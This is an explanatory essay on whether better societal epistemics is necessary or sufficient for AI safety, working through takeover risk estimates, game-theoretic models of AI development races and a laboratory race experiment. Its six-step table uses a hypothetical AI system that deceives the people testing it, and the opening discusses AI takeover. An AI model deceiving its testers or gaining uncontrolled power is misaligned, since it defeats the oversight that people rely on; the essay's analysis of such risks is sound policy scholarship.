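# Why better societal epistemics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI safety

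## What is being claimed, and what do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field worry about users who use AI systems to cause harm, systems that pursue goals their makers never intended (misalignment), ordinary mistakes, and unintended damage from the way companies and states interact. The worst outcome they commonly discuss is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world and people cannot take it back.

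*AI for epistemics*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines epistemics as how people make sense of the world and figure out what is true. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, adds how people share information and work out what to trust. Societal epistemics, then, means how well a society's people and institutions form accurate beliefs and share them with decision-makers. For example, when a laboratory finds that an AI system is dangerous, good societal epistemics means that the finding reaches the minister or chief executive who can act on it, rather than getting lost or arriving as one rumour among many.

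Many people who work on AI risk think a society that reasoned better about AI would handle it safely. The opposing view is that better reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Well-informed companies and states might still race each other because of incentives, distrust, power and conflicting values, so better reasoning may not be sufficient. It may also be unnecessary, because a small informed group might keep the world safe while the public stays confused.

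### The case for better epistemics

The argument for societal epistemics starts from the fact that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, as Lukas Finnveden observes in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks many of them underestimate the chance that it will. If he is right on both counts, most takeover risk comes from "unforced errors", a tennis term for mistakes a player makes without pressure from the opponent. Finnveden says his probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. Beliefs are well calibrated when, for example, the things a person rates at 20% happen about one time in five. He reasons the same way about human extinction, which nearly all powerful people oppose. He strongly suspects that they could stop the exceptions from causing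 it.

People who understand a danger may still race towards it, an objection Finnveden addresses in a footnote. He describes a second major worry: a race whose participants see the gap between winning and losing as about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. If everyone had accurate beliefs, he expects this would happen only between states, because a government that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop its own companies from racing. He is fairly optimistic that states would also stop racing if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. He cites no experiment or historical case for this prediction about how informed actors behave.

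"More than halve" also leaves some risk in place. Someone who starts at a 30% chance of takeover and accepts the estimate ends up below 15%, which could still be far too high. So Finnveden, one of the clearest advocates of this work, does not claim that accurate beliefs are sufficient. The estimate is his probability on learning that people *will* have calibrated beliefs, so it does not measure exactly what better information would cause. A world where people have such beliefs probably also has more honest companies and more competent governments, which may account for some of the drop.

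Finnveden also argues that both good and bad epistemics can reinforce themselves. People often choose the truth when someone puts the choice to them clearly, he writes, but people who start with poor methods of inquiry cannot easily tell which new methods are better. *AI for epistemics* likewise argues that such feedback loops could easily lead society to much better or much worse epistemics than any in history. Finnveden grants that political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today, and that people can use ambiguous evidence to justify what they would rather believe. This somewhat weakens his case. If an executive doubts the risk because his company's value depends on doubting it, his false belief is part of the problem, but the incentive produced it, and more facts may not change his mind.

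*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, another LessWrong essay, makes the bolder claim that a society can largely stop endangering itself, perhaps for good, once its reasoning, coordination and control over institutions pass some threshold. Its premise, close to Finnveden's, is that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people do end it, they will have failed at thinking or at acting together. The essay acknowledges that the threshold may be high and that some differences in values may be irreconcilable. Governments would have to grow stronger to prevent catastrophic misuse of technology, and democratic oversight would have to grow with them, or the result could be a stable dictatorship.

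One reader of the essay doubted that any fixed threshold exists, because the work of improving collective reasoning never ends. The author agreed and restated the goal as a tipping point after which a society can keep solving new problems as they come up. Another reader listed failures that fit the scheme badly, such as not understanding some crucial piece of science in time, and the author conceded that "epistemics" was a stretch as a name for everything he had in mind. The threshold covers reasoning, coordination and the steering of institutions, and stretching "epistemics" to include all three can make better epistemics sufficient for safety almost by definition. If the word means only accurate beliefs that reach decision-makers, the threshold essay does not claim that better epistemics is sufficient.

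### Strict and practical readings

In logic, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Here E means "society reasons much better about AI than it does now" and S means "AI does not cause a catastrophe". Strict necessity requires P(S | not E) = 0, which means there is no chance of safety without better epistemics. Strict sufficiency requires P(S | E) = 1.

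Almost nothing in human affairs is strictly necessary or strictly sufficient for an outcome. A driver without working brakes may arrive safely by luck, and a driver with them may be hit by another car, but brakes still make driving safer. Similarly, it is easy to show that better societal epistemics is neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for AI safety, but we learn very little from this about how much it would help.

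On the practical reading, which is harder to assess, necessity depends on whether there is a realistic path to safety without better societal epistemics, one that a sensible person could plan around. Sufficiency depends on whether better epistemics alone would make safety likely if incentives, distrust and the distribution of power stayed as they are.

Holden Karnofsky argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that the world has a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the communities concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Companies might train and test them carefully for their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, and safe systems might then greatly outnumber unsafe ones. This counts against the claim that better societal epistemics are strictly necessary, but less against the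 claim that they are practically necessary. Karnofsky's 10% is only a lower bound, which leaves open whether the chance is good enough to plan around. One of his routes to safety also depends on a decisive demonstration of danger that persuades policymakers, which would itself improve what decision-makers know, even if late.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a wider spread of estimates for takeover risk, from 7% in the scenario with the strongest political will and institutional support to 75% where there is almost no dedicated effort. These estimates leave a 25% chance of avoiding takeover in the worst scenario and some risk even in the best. But political will may come from understanding, a frightening accident, or rivalry with another country, so the spread is at best an indirect measure of what epistemics can do.

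Safety can also rest on several protections at once, which makes it harder for any one of them to be necessary. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on how to reason about existential risk from AI, illustrates this kind of layered protection with the Covid pandemic, where closing borders was one layer among several. More layers make a disaster less likely, provided that the layers fail independently. If four independent layers each stop half of the disasters that reach them, one in sixteen gets through. Removing one layer doubles the danger to one in eight, but safety is still the more likely result.

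The same paper warns that layers may depend on each other, so four layers in a model may amount to only two in reality. If the four layers above always fail in pairs, one disaster in four gets through. This dependence is probably the best argument that better epistemics is close to necessary in practice. Company safety teams, regulators and treaties are less separate than they look, because all of them work badly if the people who run them misjudge the danger. A lucky technical fact, such as alignment turning out to be easy, does not depend on anyone's judgement in that way.

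### From evidence to outcome

The second practical question, about sufficiency, depends on what must happen between learning a fact and reaching a safe result. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi distinguishes two ways in which societies blunder. Sometimes people misunderstand the facts or fail to foresee a challenge, and sometimes they know about a problem but do too little or fail to act together. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt divide the work into identifying challenges and strategies, coordinating on the strategies, and implementing them. A finer division has six steps, illustrated here by the discovery that a new type of AI system deceives the people who test it.

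| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone finds the deception and establishes that it is real | Tests miss it |
| Belief among those who decide | Executives and officials accept the finding | They never hear of it, or prefer to doubt it |
| Common knowledge | Each of them knows that the others accept it too | Each suspects that the rest are unconvinced |
| Willingness to act | They prefer the cost of caution to the risk | The profit is theirs and most of the risk falls on others |
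| Agreement | They settle on what everyone will do | They cannot agree on who gives up what |
| Enforcement | They keep to it, and can check that others do | Somebody cheats in secret |

Better epistemics acts most directly on the first three steps. It also helps with parts of the later ones, because accurate beliefs can change what people are willing to do, and enforcement depends on verification (checking that a party does what it promised). But the later steps can fail even when everyone knows all the facts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe cases in which all the decision-makers would welcome an agreement if they could trust everyone to follow it, but lack of trust prevents it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

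Finnveden's estimate depends on how likely those later steps are to succeed. Let B be the chance that the first three steps succeed, and A the chance that the last three follow once they have. The chance of failure by this route is then 1 − AB. If the first three steps were certain to succeed, B would be 1 and the chance of failure would fall to 1 − A. For that to more than halve the chance of failure, A must be greater than 1/(2 − B). If B is one half, A must exceed two thirds, and even if B is close to zero, A must exceed one half. This simple model treats a breakdown at any step as equally dangerous. Under that assumption, the chance of failure more than halves only if people who know the danger, and know that the others know it, go on to act, agree and enforce more often than not.

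The gain is smaller with less favourable numbers. If each of the six steps succeeds four times in five, all six succeed about 26% of the time. Perfecting the first three raises that to 51%. This is a large improvement and worth a good deal of effort, but failure is still about as likely as success.

### Who has to know

"Society understands the risk" can mean that experts understand it, that decision-makers do, or that the public does. Often one of these groups understands a risk and another does not. Qureshi's examples include powerful institutions that for decades ignored what climate scientists knew. Officials may also hold a secret assessment that voters have never seen, or the public may fear something that most experts consider minor.

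Under Finnveden's definition, a society has good epistemic processes when its important decisions are made by people or AI systems with informed and unbiased beliefs. A country could meet this definition even if most of its citizens had never heard of AI takeover. The public matters mainly because it influences the decision-makers, for instance by voting, and that influence will differ between a company's decision to release a product and a parliament's decision to ban one. Someone who denies that *public* understanding is necessary may therefore agree with Finnveden completely.

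### Four ideas from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is useful here because it identifies when knowledge changes behaviour.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Someone who lights a wood stove enjoys the heat while the neighbours breathe the smoke, and he may light it even if he knows exactly what the smoke does to their lungs. *Epistemics and coordination*, a 2026 critique by a supporter of AI tools for better reasoning, gives AI risk as an example, since some people now profit from risks whose costs they do not bear. It also mentions people who simply want different things and would not agree however much evidence they shared.

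A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, the owners of two rival shops might both like Sundays off. Each number is how good a result is for the first owner, and the second owner's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Second shop closes | Second shop opens |
|---|---|---|
| First shop closes | 3 | 1 |
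| First shop opens | 4 | 2 |

Opening beats closing in both columns, so both shops open and each owner gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had closed. Neither owner has misunderstood anything, and a perfect forecast of the other's plans would not help, because opening is better whatever the other does. A change in the payoffs would help, such as a legal fine for Sunday trading, or the expectation of meeting again in later weeks, so that each owner can respond to the other's opening by opening too.

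In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other side cooperates, and defecting is best if it does not. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both go after the stag, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and one who hunts hares gets 2 regardless. If a hunter believes the other will go after the stag with probability *q*, joining the stag hunt is worth 4*q* on average, so it is the better choice when *q* is above one half. The best choice depends on what each hunter believes about the other, so a trustworthy message can lead both to cooperate when they otherwise would not.

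A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, the tenants of a cold building might each be willing to withhold rent if the others did. Each tenant knows that the heating is broken and that she is angry, but she doesn't know whether her neighbors are angry enough to join in, or whether they know that she is. A meeting where they all hear each other complain could start a rent strike, even if nobody learns anything new about the heating.

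Finnveden relies on this when he discusses brinkmanship, in which states deliberately run a shared risk to make the other side back down. He suspects that countries would find a better way if it were common knowledge that the contest would probably end in doom, though he allows that even the best strategy might carry a small chance of extinction. His hope is reasonable if an AI race resembles the piano or the rent strike. If it resembles the two shops, the states could keep racing even when the danger is common knowledge.

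## In theory, would developers who all know the risk still race?

Developers who all know the risk would still race in some situations but not in others, even within the same game-theoretic model. The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is, how much each racer adds to that chance, and how the loss from a disaster compares with the prize for winning.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are building similar AI systems. Each can race or hold back to make its system safe. If both hold back, they split the market and get 50 each. If only one races, it wins 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 100, so each expects 50.

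Racing can also cause a disaster, in which case each developer gains nothing and loses 100. The chance of disaster is p₁ if one developer races, p₂ if both do, and zero if neither does. All these numbers are common knowledge.

A lone racer wins 100 with probability 1 − p₁ and loses 100 with probability p₁, so it expects 100 − 200p₁. The developer that holds back wins nothing and still loses 100 with probability p₁, so it expects −100p₁. When both race, each expects 50(1 − p₂) − 100p₂, or 50 − 150p₂.

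| Chance of disaster if one races / if both race | Each, if both hold back | Lone racer | Its rival, who held back | Each, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 50 | 90 | −5 | 35 |
| 30% / 35% | 50 | 40 | −30 | −2.5 |
| 30% / 60% | 50 | 40 | −30 | −40 |

If the chance of disaster is 5% when one developer races and 10% when both do, each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (an expected payoff of 90 rather than 50) or races (35 rather than −5). So both race and expect 35 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers knowingly run a 10% chance of disaster.

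With risks of 30% and 35%, a lone racer expects only 40, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But if the rival races, a developer loses 2.5 on average by racing and 30 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, in which it is stable for both developers to hold back or for both to race.

With 30% and 60%, a second racer raises the risk so much that a developer does better to hold back even if its rival races. Each developer therefore holds back, whatever it expects the other to do.

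More generally, a developer does better by racing if its rival holds back and p₁ is below 25%, or if its rival races and p₂ is below 1/3 + 2p₁/3. In a fourth case, only the first condition on the probabilities is met. If p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 50%, for example, a lone racer expects 80, its rival −10, and two racers −25 each. Each developer then wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, a situation game theorists call chicken. Knowing the danger gives each developer a reason to avoid a joint race, but also a reason to convince the other that it will never stop.

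### What accurate beliefs change

Suppose the true chance of disaster is 30% if one developer races and 60% if both do, but both developers believe the chances are 5% and 10%. They race, and given the true chances, each can expect to lose 40. If they learn the truth, both hold back and get 50, so better beliefs solve the problem here, as the optimists expect. This requires neither trust nor common knowledge, because holding back is better for each developer whatever its rival believes. If only one of them learns the truth, it still holds back, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%.

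If the true chances are 30% and 35%, learning them helps but may not be enough to prevent a race. Let *q* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 50*q* − 30(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 40*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above about 73%. Two developers who each think the other is 70% likely to hold back will therefore both race, even though both know the danger exactly and would prefer mutual restraint. They lack a reason to trust each other, and more research on the danger won't give them one.

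When the true chances are 5% and 10%, accurate beliefs do not stop the race and can even start one. Developers who wrongly believed the chances were 30% and 60% would hold back, but they would race if they learned the true numbers. Their expected payoff would then fall from 50 to 35, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 10%.

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. A forum post called *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about states racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. It argues that the assumptions that motivate this race are also reasons against it. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then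 racing raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the systems, and damage to liberal democracy. On those assumptions, states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. This supports work on epistemics up to a point, since a state that does not believe in the dangers will not see a stag hunt. But states that do see one still have the 73% problem, or some version of it.

### How bad is the disaster?

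With the payoffs above, states would still race even if they all put the chance of AI takeover at 20%, a level at which Finnveden is fairly optimistic that they would stop. If the chance of disaster is 20% whether one side races or both do, a side that races expects 60 if the other holds back and 20 if the other races too. A side that holds back against a racer expects −20. Racing is therefore better whatever the other side does.

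But in these payoffs, the disaster is only as bad as the prize is good. If the disaster is a loss of 1,000 instead, chances of 5% and 10% are enough to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that takes extinction seriously might well think it more than ten times as bad as winning is good. So predicting what informed actors will do requires knowing how bad they think the disaster would be compared with winning, as well as how likely they think it is.

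*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this point. Two states, one of which may be ahead in capability, each choose to race to ASI or to pause. The model varies the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, and the harm from losing control, which can exceed the value of a safe win. A state that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from expert surveys.

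There are four possible "worlds." If states think losing control of AI would be a small harm compared with losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think losing control would be worse than that, they may face a stag hunt, and if they think it would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In the fourth world, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful rival. The worked game has no such world because its developers are identical. In this world, informing the leading state of the risk is not enough to prevent racing, since the laggard needs convincing too.

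Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the cost they perceive, so persuading a state that the danger is worse can move it from one world to another. This is some of the best theoretical support for improving decision-makers' beliefs. However, the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model shows that a mutual pause can be rational, but not whether governments will ever see the cost as high enough.

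Tan (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hits both sides equally. A side that waits would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused. The harm therefore reduces the payoff from waiting as much as the payoff from deploying, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

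In the worked game, suppose the chance of disaster is the same, *p*, whether one developer races or both do, and let D be the loss from a disaster. Against a rival that races, racing gives 50(1 − *p*) − D*p*, and holding back gives −D*p*. Both payoffs include the same expected loss, so racing is better by 50(1 − *p*) however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster makes more races unprofitable without stopping any of them. He also predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten everyone, would fail to slow the race.

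Tan contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider players who have not started racing, while his players are already racing and expect their rival to continue. Both results can be right in a stag hunt, because it has two stable outcomes and each result describes one of them. This suggests that a shared understanding of the danger is more useful before a race begins than after.

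Tan's cancellation also depends on an extra racer adding nothing to the danger. If the chance of disaster goes from 30% to 60% when the second developer joins in, the harm from a disaster does not cancel out, and great enough harm stops the race. It's hard to say which assumption is closer to reality. If one of two leading developers drops out, the other may have less reason to hurry and the risk may fall a good deal, while one of ten dropping out would probably change much less.

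### When someone else pays

The worked game leaves out externalities, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a market failure in AI development. In its example, people use an AI system to make sexual images of someone without consent, and the cost of developing the system does not include the harm to the victim. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful one.

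In the game with chances of 30% and 60%, informed developers hold back. Now suppose a disaster still wipes out any gain, but a developer loses only 20 because the other 80 falls on the public. A lone racer then expects 70 − 6 = 64, and its rival −6. Two racers expect 20 − 12 = 8 each. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (64 rather than 50) or races (8 rather than −6), so the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, even though they know this makes the chance of disaster 60%.

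With these chances, a developer that bears less than two thirds of the original loss will race. Telling it more about the risk to the public makes no difference unless it cares about the public or someone makes it pay. Tan proposes two remedies, both of the second kind: legal liability large enough to cover the harm to both players, and an agreement to share the prize, which makes coming first less valuable.

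*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, where speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

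In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains why a firm would enter such a race. A catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is Tan's reasoning applied to companies. Dziuda and her co-authors think it helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. These executives may sincerely want rules that slow everyone down. In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

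### The size of the lead

So far the developers have had only two choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let them choose how careful to be. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

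A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds first, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and let D now stand for the lead of the more capable one. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by going below *s* − D. The laggard would then win, but its AI would succeed with probability just under *s* − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* − D > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > D/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses *s* = min(1, D/*e*), which means complete safety if D/*e* is 1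 or more.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, for an expected payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same payoff (0.5 × 0.4) by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3 and expect almost 0.3, rather than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader knows that its AI is more likely than not to cause a disaster, but if it chose a higher safety level, the laggard would win with even fewer precautions.

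A larger lead or less enmity makes the result safer, and neither requires anyone to learn anything about AI risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by all firms to give away a share of any enormous profits. The promise makes losing less bad compared with winning, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose firms pledge half of the prize and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. A leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 36%. This works only if the firms believe that the winner will keep its promise.

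### Knowing the risk and knowing the rival

*Racing to the Precipice* is better known for another result, which its authors call "the curse of too much information". They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each capability is drawn at random from a range that starts at zero, and a wide range means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

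| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their positions, because each has to choose one safety level for every situation. An informed team can instead cut its precautions when the race is close. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

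The harmful information here is about *capabilities*, so this isn't an argument against better societal epistemics in general. Every team in every column already knows how likely disaster is at its safety level. The model therefore can't show that spreading knowledge of the *risk* is harmful, although it does show that a very dangerous race may continue despite such knowledge. In practice, the two kinds of information can arrive together. If a company publishes a test in which its new system carries out a cyberattack, rivals learn that such systems are dangerous and that they themselves have fallen behind.

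The curse may also be rarer than this model suggests. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, point out that Armstrong and colleagues let the team with the best score win for certain, however small its margin. Real research involves luck. They therefore add a parameter *m* for the decisiveness of the race, which measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

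e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.72, not enmity. When *m* is zero, each side has an even chance whatever its score. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1, and about 98% of the time if *m* is 20. Decisiveness is separate from the value of the prize. A lottery with a huge jackpot has very low decisiveness, since effort hardly affects who wins.

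Public knowledge of capabilities has two opposing effects. States compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, because the other is unlikely to catch up. But if they learn that they are close, they may drop their precautions to gain a small edge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

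They mention the atomic bomb as a case in which false beliefs about a rival drove a race. American officials did not know how close Germany was to building one. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information about Germany's progress might have reduced the pressure to hurry, even without teaching anyone more about the dangers of a nuclear explosion.

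In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also argue that the earlier model's prediction does not match what AI companies do, since leading laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested heavily in safety. This is fairly weak evidence, because the companies may have had other reasons to invest in safety, or may not yet have believed that the race was near its end. It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. The article suggests that decisiveness is high when a new technology builds on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. Companies that improve AI by scaling up known methods fit the first description, but nobody knows whether those methods will be enough for the most powerful systems.

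Emery-Xu and colleagues relax another assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can also cause one, the race becomes more dangerous overall. Each side gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, so it takes fewer, much as countries do less to cut carbon emissions when others share the benefit. They end their summary by warning against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

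### Races in which developers can respond

In a real race, a developer can watch its rival and change speed, which none of the games above allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate in the background and determines how capable a system can be without danger. While the most capable system is beyond that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible, and its chance per year (the hazard) is higher the further the system is past the limit.

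The equilibria broadly match those in the worked game. With a low hazard, both firms race. With an intermediate hazard, racing and pacing (keeping development in step with safety) are both possible, as in a stag hunt. With a high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Pacing can hold without a treaty or a regulator because each firm can see the other's progress and would respond if the other sped up.

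Suppose that racing side by side makes each firm's profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. Pacing then gives up half of that growth, or five percentage points a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two level firms do better by pacing together only if the hazard of racing is equivalent to at least 5% a year. Below that, they would race even if they trusted each other completely. People outside the firms might find a 4% annual chance of catastrophe intolerable, but in this model the firms lose only their profits. Even developers who can cooperate would therefore still need a reason to care about everyone else's losses.

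Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, so secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Information about a rival therefore helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found a curse of too much information. Teams in their model use that information to decide how many corners to cut, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model use it to catch cheating.

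*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which successful strategies spread through a population of developers. It does not assume that developers reason about the risk. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Consider a short race where skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. By the formulas the paper starts from, if the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though the population as a whole would do better to be safe. Above 78%, safe development wins without any regulation. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the developers as a group. The middle range shrinks considerably when some developers have many more connections than others, because a few influential developers can lead the rest towards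 safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast companies that know the risk would go. It models three companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company understands the hazard and decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

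Gan separates two reasons for the gap in risk. Each company counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. On average, this contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If every company published its discoveries at once, both reasons would disappear in the model, because nobody could get ahead and each company would face the danger its own research created. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way.

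These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that speed. The model is therefore a possible explanation for a race between informed companies, but not independent evidence that they would race that fast. For some inputs, such as a chance of catastrophe below about 12% at full speed, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour.

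Some informed companies may prefer to let a rival go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can cause companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company that expects to learn a lot by watching might hold back even if it doesn't care about safety.

Most of these models assume that developers work out the best response to their situation and follow it. People may not behave that way. For instance, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory race tended to take more risks once they were losing.

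## What do people do in experiments when the shared risk is known?

When experimenters tell players exactly how risky a choice is, many still take the risk if they are competing for a prize. Players cooperate more often when the group shares the loss, but their success depends heavily on whether they know where the danger starts.

### A race with a private risk

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split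 the prize.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players had to pass a comprehension test and saw their current risk on the screen in every round, so ignorance of the rules probably explains little of what they did.

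The main analysis covers 338 participants. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers added the 10% version later. Its players took significantly more risks in a simple comparison, but the difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

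Some Unsafe play made sense even at 90%. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points. But if both choose Unsafe every time, each expects about 7. Each player is therefore tempted to take slightly more risk than the other, and if both give in, they can end up far worse off than if they had stayed safe.

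In the main analysis, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. This finding is exploratory: the researchers looked for it after their original predictions had failed, which raises the risk that it is due to chance. In the type of statistical model they had planned in advance, the rival's last move narrowly missed significance, and the player's own last move was a stronger predictor.

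The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play in some statistical models but not others, and mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. The rules of the game may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player certain to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round by choosing Unsafe, without risk. A company that comes second in a real AI race would still be exposed to a disaster.

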